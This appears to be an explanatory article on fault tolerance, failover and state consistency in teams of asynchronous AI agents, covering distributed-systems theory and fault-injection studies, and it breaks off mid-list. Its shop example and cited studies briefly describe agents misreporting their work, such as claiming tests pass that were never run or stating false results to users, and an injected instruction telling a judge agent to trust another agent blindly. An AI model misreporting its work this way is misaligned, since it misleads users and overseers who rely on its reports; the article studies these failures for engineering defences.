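# Fault tolerance, failover and state consistency in networks of asynchronous AI agents

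## What can go wrong when AI agents work at the same time?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software, such as reading a file, running a command or querying a database. Many AI systems now run several agents at once on one job. Fault tolerance is such a system's ability to keep working when part of it breaks. Failover means passing a broken part's work to another part, and state consistency means that the files and databases the agents share do not contradict one another. Engineers developed most of the theory behind these ideas for databases and computer networks, from the 1970s onward. Much of it applies to language-model agents, although they violate a few of its assumptions.

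It is already common for one agent to hand work to another. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding sessions collected from open-source developers. In 48% of the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the agent delegated at least one task to another agent. Some products use many more agents. Kimi Agent Swarm, for example, coordinates up to a hundred on one job, according to *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

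A smaller team is enough to show the trouble. Suppose four agents share the code repository of an online shop, and the job is to add discount codes. A planner divides the work, one worker writes the price calculation, a second worker writes the checkout page that uses it, and a checker runs the tests and approves or rejects the result. Something can go wrong at each point:

- The planner sends the first worker its task, and the message never arrives. The worker sits idle while the planner waits for a result.
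- The first worker stops halfway through an edit and leaves behind a file that no longer runs.
- The second worker reads the price file and spends two minutes writing the checkout page. In those two minutes the first worker renames the function that the page calls.
- The second worker reports that its tests pass, although it ran none.
- The checker takes so long that the planner starts a replacement. Now two checkers return verdicts, and the verdicts differ.

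The example of the renamed function comes from *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which points out that the program breaks even though both agents do their own jobs correctly. *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a real, cruder case. Meiklejohn had two copies of Claude Code working in separate copies of one project. Both wrote a database migration (a numbered script that changes the structure of a database) and numbered it 267, and the later one silently overwrote the earlier one.

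### What an agent can and cannot see

An agent works in a loop, which *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes. The model receives all the text gathered so far and writes some reasoning, usually with one or more tool calls, which are structured requests for actions outside the model, such as reading a named file. The surrounding software runs the calls and adds the results to the text, and the loop starts again. Most of the set-ups measured in the paper averaged between 12 and 62 rounds of this loop per task.

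Each agent has its own context, which is the text its model receives at a given step, including the results of earlier tool calls. Shared state is everything outside these private contexts that more than one agent can change, such as files, database tables and the settings of a running service. Yang and colleagues also count an agent's mailbox, because other agents write to it. An orchestrator is an agent or ordinary program that hands out work to other agents and collects their results, as the planner does in the shop example.

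An agent can access the shared state only through tool calls, and its context normally only grows. If the second worker read the price file at ten o'clock, that version stays in its context even if the file later changes. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) describes such results as snapshots. The agent doesn't learn of the change unless it reads the file again or another program notifies it.

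This arrangement closely resembles a distributed system, which is a set of separate machines that cooperate by sending messages. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) bases the comparison on four shared properties: each member works from local information, the members exchange messages, they work at the same time, and any of them can go wrong. The comparison is useful because it lets us draw on decades of results about distributed systems, including some about what no design can achieve.

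### Slow or dead?

A system is asynchronous if it has no shared clock and no guaranteed limit on how long a message or a step takes. (Programmers also use the word for software that accepts new input while it is still busy. Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, use it that way, for models that take in speech or video while they reason.)

Suppose the planner has heard nothing from the first worker for two minutes. The worker may have crashed, the task may never have reached it, or its answer may have been lost on the way back. The worker may also be working normally and waiting for a slow test run. The planner cannot tell these cases apart, because it receives no message in any of them. Asking whether the worker is alive does not help much, because a missing reply could have the same causes. Waiting longer does not settle the matter in principle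 either, because an asynchronous system sets no limit on how long a healthy worker may take.

In practice, some healthy calls are slow enough that a timeout will mistake them for failures. *SAGA* (2026) reports that in production systems, half of all calls that execute code finish within 0.18 seconds and 95% within 2.4 seconds, but the slowest 1% take 28 seconds or more. A planner that gave up after 1.8 seconds, ten times the median delay, would treat at least one healthy call in twenty as failed. Waiting 28 seconds would still misjudge one call in a hundred, and over thirty independent calls, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 26%. Web research has an even longer tail. On the BrowseComp web research test, *SPORK* (2026) found a median tool delay of 1.19 seconds and a 95th percentile of 70 seconds.

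### Kinds of fault, and two kinds of promise

A fault is something going wrong in a part, and a failure is the whole system not doing its job. The purpose of fault tolerance is to keep faults from becoming failures. The theory sorts faults by how badly the part behaves:

| Fault | What the part does | In the shop example |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Stops and does nothing more | The first worker dies in the middle of an edit |
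| Omission | Keeps running but fails to send or receive some messages | The planner's task never reaches the worker |
| Timing | Gives the right answer outside the agreed time | The checker's verdict arrives after its replacement has started |
| Byzantine | Behaves in any way at all, including sending false or contradictory messages | The second worker reports tests that it never ran |

Each kind of fault includes the ones above it as special cases. A crashed part omits every message from some moment on, an omitted message is infinitely late, and a Byzantine part can fail in all these ways and also send false messages. A design that withstands Byzantine faults therefore withstands the others, but it usually needs more resources. Timing faults exist only where there is a deadline, so in a fully asynchronous system, which has no deadlines, an answer is never too late to count as correct.

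A Byzantine fault need not be malicious, although the name comes from a story about treacherous generals. Meiklejohn applies the term to agents that invent a plausible fix that passes its own tests and that another agent then builds on. By his account, every agent is potentially Byzantine each time it responds. The definition does cover such cases, but most agent errors are unintentional, and these may be easier to catch than deliberate deception by an agent that adapts to the checks.

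Designers divide a system's guarantees into two kinds. A safety property is a guarantee that something bad never happens, for example that the shop's main branch never contains code that the checker rejected. ("Safety" has a much narrower meaning here than in "AI safety".) A liveness property is a guarantee that something good eventually happens, for example that every task ends with a verdict. Observers can identify the moment a safety property is violated, but a liveness violation is harder to identify because the required event may still happen later.

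Safety and liveness guarantees conflict whenever an agent stops responding. A planner that never replaces a silent worker will never have two workers editing the same file, but its job may hang forever. Replacing silent workers quickly keeps the job moving but risks having two workers edit the same file. A safety guarantee means little without a liveness guarantee, because a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property.

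### The impossibility result of 1985

Some decisions need the whole group. Suppose all four agents must either merge the discount feature or discard it, and a split decision would leave the repository inconsistent. This is called the consensus problem, and *The Impossibility of Asynchronous Consensus*, a set of University of Rochester lecture slides, gives its three requirements. Every working member must decide in finite time (termination), all must decide on the same value (agreement), and the value must be one that a working member proposed (validity). Agreement and validity are safety properties, and termination is a liveness property.

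No deterministic protocol can guarantee all three in a fully asynchronous network if even one member may crash. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (FLP) proved this in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985). Their proof holds even if the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, no member lies, and at most one member stops. It also holds if only at least one member, rather than every member, has to decide eventually. According to The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (2008), the result settled a dispute that had lasted five to ten years.

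The proof is easiest to picture as a game against a scheduler that controls how long each message takes. A moment in the run is open if both outcomes, merge and discard, are still possible from there. Fischer and colleagues first show that at least one starting position is open. The possible starting positions can be arranged in a line so that each differs from its neighbour in a single agent's initial vote. If none were open, somewhere in the line a position that always ends in "discard" would be next to one that always ends in "merge", and the two would differ only in one agent's vote. If that agent crashed before sending anything, the remaining agents would receive exactly the same messages in both cases and have to reach the same decision, which is a contradiction.

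The other half of the proof shows that the scheduler can keep the run open. For any open moment and any waiting message, some order of events delivers the message and leaves the run open. By repeating this, the scheduler can deliver every message and let every agent keep taking steps, yet prevent a decision forever. No agent crashes in this endless run. The possibility of a crash is enough to prevent a decision, because a protocol that must tolerate a crashed agent cannot wait indefinitely for one that may only be slow.

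The theorem means only that every protocol has some sequence of delays in which it never finishes, and such sequences may be very rare. It also depends on the possibility of a crash during the run, since Fischer and colleagues gave a protocol that always succeeds if more than half of the members are working at the start and none of them crashes later.

Practical systems get around the result by dropping one of its assumptions. The crudest method is a timeout, where the planner treats a worker as dead after a set period of silence. The planner may be wrong, so a good design ensures that a mistake only causes delay and does not corrupt anything. A more careful method is to assume partial synchrony, meaning that message delays have a limit but nobody knows it, or that the limit holds only after some unknown moment. Protocols of this kind preserve safety however late messages arrive, but guarantee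 progress only once delays stay within the limit. Most of them make decisions by quorum, a number of members whose agreement is enough. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states that the theorem also limits coordination among agents and that practical protocols assume partial synchrony.

Agents can also use randomness to reach agreement. Fischer and colleagues noted that one might require termination "only with probability 1". If members who see no clear majority toss a coin for their next vote, the tosses will eventually match, so the probability that the protocol runs forever is zero. Language models also produce random output, but it can't be assumed to work as a coin toss, because nothing guarantees that two agents break a tie independently or that both answers keep a reasonable chance of coming up.

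### How agents differ from ordinary servers

Distributed computing theory was designed for ordinary servers, which answer in milliseconds and exchange messages in a fixed format. Mieczkowski and colleagues concede that language-model teams do not meet all of its assumptions. Four differences matter most for what follows.

**A step takes seconds to minutes.** In one set of test calls, *Held While Waiting* (2026) found a median wait of 4.23 seconds for a short answer of about 137 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). In the same study's deployed agents, each further token of output added about 0.019 seconds, so a new file of 2,000 tokens would add nearly 40 seconds. Yang and colleagues contrast this slow inference with tools that finish in milliseconds. Saving a file is that fast, but searching the web can take longer than the model call. In the system described in *When Planning Fails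 Despite Correct Execution* (2026), a model call took about 3 seconds and a search with its follow-up browsing took about 80. A whole turn, from a user's request to the agent's reply, takes even longer. Baumann and colleagues found a mean of 6.3 minutes for requests to write code and 3.5 minutes for requests to understand or test it.

Long steps give other agents more time to change things. Suppose other agents change a file at random moments, once every ten minutes on average. The chance of a change during a five-millisecond database transaction is about 1 in 120,000, compared with about 39% during a five-minute agent turn.

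**A repeated step gives a different output.** Many recovery methods restart a failed program and rely on it to repeat what it did before. But an agent's output is sampled from a probability distribution, as *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) stresses, so a restarted agent may choose a different function name or plan. *IDE-Bench* (2026) gave models five attempts at each of 80 programming tasks. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 31% of the tasks on the first attempt and 71% in at least one of the five, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose only from 87.5% to 88.75%. Stronger models seem to pass or fail more predictably, but two passing solutions may still contain different code, and another agent's half-finished work may fit only one of them.

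**A message can be wrong and still readable.** Network software attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the contents, to each packet of data and discards any packet whose number does not match. English sentences have no such check, so if the planner's instruction loses the word "not" or names last week's file, the worker can still read the instruction and acts on it. Errors can also build up gradually. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes messages that drift in meaning from one exchange to the next with no obvious error at any single step. Such errors can cause a silent failure, in which a run continues without any error signal and ends with a wrong result. Experiments have since measured how often this happens by damaging messages on purpose.

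**Agents read far more than they change.** Lyu and colleagues observe that agents search entire repositories and list everything on a server before changing anything. When *SWE-sweep* (2026) had agents find and fix bugs, Claude Opus read an average of 159 different files per repository, and another model, Terra, read 49. The gap between files read and files changed also varies considerably by model. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) found that about 80% of successful runs with Alibaba's Qwen models opened more than twice as many files as they included in the final change, while the two numbers were close in about a third of successful Opus runs.

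Counting actions instead of files narrows the gap. Of the two million tool calls that Baumann and colleagues logged, 22% read files or searched text, and 16% edited or created files. But a single search can cover a whole repository, and many of the shell commands they counted separately also read files.

Reading many files is riskier because of when agents read them. Baumann and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both found that agents mostly read early in a task and write late. By the time an agent writes, much of the information it relies on is old, and another agent may have changed any of the files it read. Giving each worker its own files to edit doesn't prevent this. In the shop example, the two workers never edit the same file, but the checkout page still calls a function that no longer exists.

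## What happens when messages between agents are lost, late or damaged?

Damaged messages are too rare and unpredictable to wait for, so researchers create them on purpose. In this method, called fault injection, a small program sits between two parts of a system and drops, delays or changes messages while everything else runs as usual. Engineers used it on hardware long before language models existed, and Netflix made it famous by switching off parts of its own running service, a practice known as chaos engineering. A good experiment also runs each task without the fault, since agents often fail for other reasons. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that records matching traces of the normal and faulty runs, although users still have to compare the two themselves.

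Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, applied the method to messages between agents. Their teams worked on 100 tasks involving an online shop, an administration site, a discussion forum, software repairs and office work. The researchers intercepted messages at three points, which also exist in the discount-code job from the previous section:

- A request tells an agent what to do, like the planner's task for the first worker.
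- An observation brings back the result of a tool call, such as the output of a test run.
- An evidence handoff passes finished results to the agent that checks them or decides on them, as when a worker sends its test results to the checker.

The main experiment used six faults. In one, the request never arrived. The other five affected the evidence handoff: the evidence never arrived, arrived after its deadline, had parts missing, had altered content, or was replaced by an older message.

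Each task ran in three team structures. In the "Sequential" team, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision. The "Hierarchical" team has only a worker and a supervisor, which delegates the task, checks the evidence and decides. The "Flat" team is the Sequential chain plus a direct line from the worker to the final decision-maker. The experiment used three models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models with 27 billion and 9 billion parameters) and three repetitions, which gave 15,882 runs in which a fault took effect.

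Of these runs, 80.2% failed. The failure rate varied only moderately with the type of fault, from 73.4% for messages that missed their deadline to 85.5% for messages with parts missing. Some of the failures were due to strict scoring. In several task sets, a run passed only if the expected evidence had reached the final decision. One forum run gave the expected answer but failed because three required pieces of evidence were missing.

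The 80.2% also applies only to faults that reach an agent. In 3,600 further runs, Zhou and colleagues introduced lower-level faults, such as lost packets or cut connections. They recorded no agent-level symptoms in 36% of those runs. Corrupted packets never led to corrupted messages, presumably because checksums caught them. When a message reaches an agent with parts missing or altered, the cause is more likely to be in the software that assembles, stores and forwards messages.

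### Loud and silent failures

Zhou and colleagues had complete detection records for 8,335 failures, about two thirds of the total. Most of these failures came with some error signal, but 20.7% were silent. The silent share depended heavily on the type of fault.

| Injected fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Evidence arrives with parts missing | 76.2% |
| Evidence arrives with altered content | 26.3% |
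| Older message arrives instead | 10.0% |
| Request never arrives | 2.3% |
| Evidence never arrives | 0% |
| Evidence misses its deadline | 0% |

If software expects a message by a deadline, it can easily detect that the message is missing and report an error. A message with incomplete evidence looks normal, so nothing prompts the software or the verifier to stop.

Tan, Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern with AgentChaos (2026), a tool that damages the replies agents receive from their language models instead of the messages they send each other. Replies cut off at 30% of their length caused the largest drop in accuracy. Server errors and timeouts did less harm because agent systems usually detect them and try again. Attempts to diagnose truncated replies from the agent's output named the right cause only 4.3% of the time.

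In *AgentCheck* (2026), five agent set-ups also handled failed tool calls better than bad data from tools. On average, they passed between 8.6 and 10 out of ten tests when a tool call failed to execute properly, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when the tool returned bad data.

Partial data did much less harm in *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026), which tested single agents on 20 short tasks such as booking a meeting or a flight. With partial tool responses, 97.5% of runs succeeded, compared with 98.75% for timeouts and 93.75% when the tool refused calls for exceeding a rate limit. Each figure comes from only 80 runs, so the gap between timeouts and rate limits amounts to four runs. The tasks also took only about two to five tool calls on average, and an agent that received a partial response could call the tool again, which a verifier at the end of a chain often cannot do.

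He, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *SSCBench* that an agent that seems to ignore a silent failure may not have seen any evidence of it yet. In one of their tests, an airline's booking tool reports a successful change without making it. The agent could discover this by reading the booking again, but it may first tell the customer that the flight has changed. In 44 runs, an agent relied on a false fact and received evidence against it at some point. The evidence came before the agent first used the fact in only 17 of those runs. In the other 27, an earlier check would have been the useful remedy, because better judgement cannot help an agent that has seen nothing suspicious.

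### Can the team get the information again?

The same fault can be harmless at one point in a job and fatal at another. Zhou and colleagues showed this by losing one message at each of the three points and counting only tasks that the same team solved without a fault. These are the success rates for DeepSeek on the administration site:

| Team | Request lost | Observation lost | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
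| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

The traces show why losing an observation did so much less damage than losing the evidence in the Sequential and Hierarchical teams. On the administration site, an agent fetches tables from a web page in a loop, so it may fetch another after the first is lost. The agent received a later table in 82 of 110 such runs, and 74 of those 82 succeeded. The other 28 all failed. The evidence handoff happens after the loop ends, and none of the 110 matching runs made another tool call.

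On the other tasks (forum, software and office), no run succeeded after a request or observation was lost, regardless of team shape. Zhou and colleagues found no later step in which an agent obtained the missing information again.

Whether altered evidence or missing parts do more harm depends on what the task needs. In the Flat team, altered evidence ruined 99.6% of the online shop runs but only 3.1% of the software repair runs. Missing parts ruined 53.0% of the shop runs and all of the software runs. The difference is again partly due to the scoring, because the software tasks required explicit evidence for the final decision.

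### A spare path for the evidence

Across all faults in the main experiment, Flat teams succeeded in 53.0% of runs, Sequential teams in 3.3% and Hierarchical teams in 3.2%. The direct line in the Flat team carries a copy of the evidence taken before the injected fault takes effect, so the final decision-maker still has an intact copy when the fault destroys the one sent through the verifier. The difference in success rates therefore doesn't show on its own that flat teams are far more robust.

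The choice of faults makes the difference look even larger, because five of the six affected the evidence handoff, where the spare copy helps. When the evidence never arrived, switching from Sequential to Flat raised success by 66.5 percentage points, turning 584 failed runs into successes and no successes into failures. When the evidence arrived altered, the gain was only 42.3 points, perhaps because the decision-maker then had two versions and could choose the wrong one.

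The advantage disappears when the fault occurs before the paths divide. If the request or the observation goes wrong, the worker has no good evidence to send, and both paths carry the same gap or error. In these cases the team shapes differed by at most 0.7 points. The experiment therefore measures the value of a spare path much more than the value of a flat team. A supervisor that received the worker's evidence by two independent paths might do just as well, but none of the three teams had that arrangement.

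Even where the spare path worked, it barely reduced silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of Sequential runs and 16.6% of Flat runs. It prevented so many loud failures that silent ones made up just over half of the Flat team's remaining failures.

An intact copy is also useful only if the model uses it well. When faults were introduced, Flat teams failed between 36.8% and 61.6% of the tasks they had solved without faults, depending on the model. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) found on synthetic tasks that models can have difficulty using even a complete message.

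### Resending messages and checking evidence

Zhou and colleagues also tested two kinds of protection in a separate set of 1,098 runs. One resends messages that get no response and discards duplicates, so a repeated request doesn't trigger the same action twice. The other checks whether the evidence contains what the task requires and fetches it again if not.

Each failure could be fixed by only one of the two methods. Of 106 failures without protection, resending and duplicate suppression fixed 67.9%, and evidence checks fixed the remaining 32.1%. For lost and duplicated messages, resending and duplicate suppression raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. Evidence checks raised it from 55.6% to 100% for incomplete evidence, and from 50.0% to 100% for evidence that referred to the wrong item. The two-to-one split between the methods depends on the faults chosen for this test and may differ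 elsewhere.

Resending damaged evidence repeats the damage, so a repair needs a fresh observation from a source the fault has not affected. A further experiment tested what happens as such sources disappear. When only the first handoff was corrupted, combined protection raised the Sequential team from 0 to 18 successes in 18 runs. When the replacement messages were also corrupted, the Sequential team stayed at 0, while the Flat team still solved all 18 through its direct line. When the fault reached every path, both teams failed every run, with or without protection.

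*AgentChaos* shows a similar limit. When Tan and colleagues damaged every reply from the language model instead of a few, the agent systems no longer differed in robustness, and accuracy fell by as much as 62 points.

Completing a run can also hide how close a team came to failing. In one comparison, unprotected Flat teams completed every faulty run, but in 97.2% of those runs at least one agent accepted wrong evidence. With evidence checks, the teams succeeded just as often and no longer accepted wrong evidence. The checks added little work when nothing was wrong, because they fetched evidence again only after detecting a problem. Fetching it again every time took two more web requests per run.

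### Going back to the original problem

Later agents can also get fresh information from the user's original request, if they are allowed to see it. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, tested how much this helps. Re-derivability is their term for how much of the needed information a stage can work out again from the original problem.

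Their pipeline solved arithmetic word problems in four stages: extract the facts, set up the calculation, compute, and format the answer. In the strict version, each stage after the first saw only the previous stage's output. The researchers put a bogus calculation and a wrong answer into the first stage's output, and gave the original problem to none, one, two or all three later stages. Retained accuracy is the pipeline's accuracy with this fault divided by its accuracy without it.

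| Model | Retained accuracy, strict | Retained accuracy, problem restored to all later stages | Accuracy without fault, strict pipeline | Accuracy without fault, single call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.368 | 0.692 | 0.567 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.289 | 0.711 | 0.692 | 0.817 |
| Phi-4 | 0.230 | 0.707 | 0.833 | 0.775 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.667 | 0.957 | 0.200 | 0.517 |

On Qwen3-14B, accuracy with the fault rose from about 21% to 60%. Restoring the problem only to the stage that received the faulty message produced nearly all of the improvement in retained accuracy, and added about 60 tokens to a pipeline that used 918 per problem.

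The extra text alone does not explain the improvement. When Bu and colleagues replaced every word of the restored problem with a blank, accuracy on Qwen3-14B fell to 22.1% of the fault-free level. The pipeline did better as they left more words visible.

Restoring the problem also fixed a weakness in the pipeline itself, because it raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 0.567 to 0.867 even without the fault. The gain was 30 points without the fault and 39 points with it, a difference too small to rule out chance. But in a three-stage version of the pipeline, restoring the problem helped all four models significantly more with the fault than without it.

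Even without faults, a single call to the model beat the strict pipeline on three of the four models. On the fourth, Phi-4, the pipeline's small lead could be due to chance. For these problems, dividing the work hurt results more than many faults would. Teams may still need a pipeline if stages use different tools or permissions, but adding stages does not necessarily make the answer more reliable.

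A checker also works better when it sees the original problem. On the two Qwen models, a checker that saw only the pipeline's output changed no answers, while giving it the problem raised accuracy in pipelines with the fault by 58 to 61 points. On Phi-4 and Llama, the checker without the problem lowered the accuracy of pipelines that had been working normally by 19 and 13 points, respectively. Passing along every earlier message was no substitute for the original problem, because those messages contained the injected error.

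These results come from small models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, solving 120 arithmetic problems with extended reasoning switched off. Llama solved so few problems in the strict pipeline that the fault had no detectable effect. Bu and colleagues also note that no widely used agent framework hides the original problem and all earlier messages by default. Their experiment clearly isolates one cause of failure, but it is only weak evidence of how much accuracy a modern coding team would lose.

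### Faults that software can recognise

Some communication faults cause hardly any harm. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 types of fault, including bad plans, lost memories, contradictory instructions and misdirected messages, by editing agents' prompts, rewriting their outputs or rerouting their messages. Its robustness score is the share of the tasks a system solves without a fault that it still solves with one.

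They tested three systems, using GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT writes code in a fixed sequence of roles and keeps messages in a shared pool. Table-Critic answers questions about tables and has a judge send faulty answers back for correction. Camel pairs a user agent with an assistant agent, here for online shopping. The contrast is sharpest between the first two:

| Injected fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
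|---|---|---|
| Duplicated, looping or misdirected messages | over 93% | not tested |
| Unworkable plan | 43.8–55.9% | over 89% |
| Contradictory or vague user instructions | at most 13.7% | 16.7–40.5% |
| Muddled role descriptions | 24.0–31.7% | 79.3–91.1% |
| Instruction to trust another agent blindly | 0% | 6.3% (GPT-5), 70.6% (DeepSeek-V3) |

The score of over 93% for communication faults does not necessarily contradict the 80.2% failure rate that Zhou and colleagues found, because the two studies damaged messages in different ways. Jia and colleagues duplicated messages or sent them to the wrong agents without altering their contents, while Zhou and colleagues removed or changed information that the task needed. Ordinary code can recognise a duplicate or a loop without understanding the text, and MetaGPT has such code.

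Jia and colleagues sort the defences they observed into four tiers. The mechanism tier consists of structures such as retries and review loops. The rule tier is fixed code, such as MetaGPT's duplicate filter. The prompt tier relies on the agents' instructions, and the reasoning tier relies on the model's own ability to detect that something is wrong.

The lower tiers work well on the faults they cover. When a tool call was malformed or used the wrong tool or values, their mechanisms responded in at least 85% of runs and fixed the immediate error each time they did. More than 61% of the runs in which they responded succeeded. MetaGPT's rules caught and resolved every communication fault.

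Most false facts and contradictory instructions pass through these defences because their format is correct. The main protection left is the model's own reasoning, which is much less dependable. When false facts replaced correct ones, MetaGPT kept only 45.3% of its successes with GPT-5 and 23.3% with DeepSeek-V3.

A copy of the missing information may have helped here too. When an important detail disappeared from a message, Camel kept about 67% of its successes, while MetaGPT kept more than 90%. Jia and colleagues credit MetaGPT's shared pool, where later agents could look up the detail. This explanation is plausible, but Camel and MetaGPT had different tasks, so the comparison can't isolate the pool's effect. The comparison between MetaGPT and Table-Critic has the same problem.

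### Better models or better structure?

Across these experiments, changing how information flows usually helped more than changing the model. In matched runs by Zhou and colleagues, switching to the Flat team recovered 19.3% to 27.0% of failures, while switching models recovered 0.2% to 4.5%. Part of this gap comes from the choice of faults, which also favoured the Flat team in the main experiment.

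*AgentChaos* supports the same conclusion, though less consistently than it suggests. On a test of short programming problems with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pipeline called MapCoder lost an average of 48.6 percentage points when faults were injected, while three other multi-agent systems lost between 18.5 and 24.2. *AgentChaos* describes the ranking of systems as identical on all four models tested. In its published figures for this test, MapCoder comes last on every model, but the order of the other three varies.

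*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) compared two sizes of one model. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Faults lowered the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The model with 120 billion parameters did not keep a larger share of its normal score than the one with 20 billion.

More elaborate reasoning may not help either. Gupta compared a simple agent with one that also writes a critique of its own failures. The simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 tool faults (80.9%), and the self-critiquing agent from 35 of 52 (67.3%). The difference could be chance with so few faults, but there is no sign that self-critique improved recovery.

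A more capable model can do worse when the fault is in its instructions. In Table-Critic, a judge agent normally catches wrong answers. Jia and colleagues instructed the judge to trust the answering agent unconditionally, then added errors. GPT-5 mostly followed the instruction, and the system kept 6.3% of its successes. With DeepSeek-V3, a weaker model that often didn't follow it, the system kept 70.6%.

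None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may notice damaged content more often. A stronger model still cannot recover a fact if it has no correct copy and no way to get one.

### How often do such faults occur naturally?

Fault-injection experiments measure what happens after a fault, but not how often faults occur in practice, because the experimenter sets the rate. Suppose a job involves 50 messages and each damaged message has an 80% chance of making the job fail. If one message in a thousand is damaged, about 4% of jobs will fail for this reason. If one in 100,000 is damaged, about 0.04% will.

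The averages also depend on the mix of faults. In the records from Zhou and colleagues, incomplete evidence caused about 19% of the failures, and 20.7% of all failures were silent. With the silent share for the remaining faults unchanged, the overall silent share would have been about 11% if incomplete evidence had caused 5% of the failures, and about 42% if it had caused half of them. The separate rates for each fault are therefore more useful than the average for a system with a different mix.

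Researchers test with very different mixes of faults. In the test protocol from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), 30% of injected faults are timeouts and 5% are incomplete responses. Iannillo and colleagues based their mix on 57,240 public discussions of problems and code changes in MCP software. About 71% of their injected faults were explicit errors, 19% were wrong content without an error message, and 10% were delays or missing replies.

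Public problem reports are a better guide than guesswork, but Iannillo and colleagues stress that the mix of faults in these reports does not show how often each fault occurs in operation. People mostly report problems that persist and that they can reproduce. They cannot report failures that nobody has noticed, so silent failures are probably more common than the reports suggest.

Studies without injected faults find many silent failures, though most have causes other than damaged messages. *MAESTRO* (2026) classified 75% of failures in its multi-agent tests as silent. These were mainly plausible but unusable answers from older, smaller models. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 170 silent failures in 1,030 recorded runs of security-related programming tasks.

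*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent incidents in eight weeks of running a personal assistant. They went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In one, a logging bug saved a web server's error page where the assistant expected news. The model turned the page into a report on a supposed crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and sent it to the user in a routine digest. The system had more than 4,000 automated tests, but a person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the problems. The paper covers only silent incidents, so it cannot show what share of all faults are silent.

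## How can a message be made to take effect exactly once?

Suppose the discount codes in the shop example go live with a bug, and the planner asks a payments agent to refund a customer 25 euros but gets no answer. The customer may get 50 euros if the planner repeats the request, or nothing if it doesn't.

More confirmations cannot remove this doubt. The standard proof is a story about two generals, which Jim Gray's 1978 notes on database systems made well known. Two armies camp on opposite hills and win only if they attack together. Their generals communicate through messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends "attack at dawn" and waits for confirmation. The second general confirms but cannot tell whether his confirmation arrived, so he wants it confirmed too, and so on.

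Suppose some finite exchange let both generals attack safely. The sender of the last message to arrive hears nothing afterwards, so he attacks whether or not it gets through. The other general must then attack even without it, since otherwise the sender would attack alone. The last message is therefore unnecessary. The same reasoning removes each earlier message in turn, until the two generals attack without having communicated.

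Unlike the theorem of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, this result doesn't depend on a possible crash. Unreliable messengers alone prevent certainty.

### Three delivery guarantees

The refund is an easier problem than a joint attack because the planner doesn't need to know whether the refund has gone out, as long as requesting it again does no harm.

| Guarantee | If the sender hears nothing | What the receiver does | Refunds paid |
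|---|---|---|---|
| At most once | It gives up | Carries out the request if it arrives | None or one |
| At least once | It sends the request again until it gets a confirmation | Carries out every copy | One or more |
| Exactly-once effect | It sends the request again until it gets a confirmation | Carries out the first copy and answers later copies with the stored result | One |

Engineers often call the last of these "exactly-once delivery", although the request may arrive many times and only its effect happens once. An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a price to 20 euros is idempotent by nature, but refunding 25 euros is idempotent only if the receiver recognises repeated requests.

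Never paying twice is a safety property, and it can hold however many messages the network loses. Paying eventually is a liveness property, which requires the planner to keep trying and the network to deliver a request at some point.

Suppose the network loses 5% of messages in each direction, independently. The planner gets a confirmation for an attempt with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. In 4.75% of attempts (0.95 × 0.05), the agent pays the refund but the confirmation never arrives. In the remaining 5%, the request never arrives. If the planner makes up to three attempts, all three go unconfirmed with probability 0.0975³, or about 0.0009.

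Without duplicate suppression, about 5% of customers would get their refund more than once. When three attempts went unanswered, the network had lost all three requests in only 13.5% of cases. In the other 86.5%, the agent had paid at least once. A planner that gives up after three unanswered attempts should therefore report that the outcome is unknown, because "refund failed" would usually be wrong.

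Real losses tend to cluster, so these figures are optimistic. If the connection is down for a minute, three attempts within that minute all fail.

### A reliable exchange, step by step

1. Before the first attempt, the planner's software creates an idempotency key, a unique label for this one refund. It saves the request and the key in a durable queue, which is a list on disk that survives a crash.
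2. It sends the request. The payments agent's software saves the request in its own queue and returns an acknowledgement of receipt.
3. If no acknowledgement arrives before a timeout, the planner's software sends the same request with the same key. It waits longer each time, for example 1, 2, 4 and then 8 seconds, to give an overloaded receiver time to recover. It also adds a random amount, so that many senders cut off by the same outage don't all return at the same moment.
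4. The receiving software looks up the key in its record of handled keys. If the key is new, it marks the key as in progress and starts work. If the work is still in progress, it replies with that status. If the work is finished, it returns the stored result.
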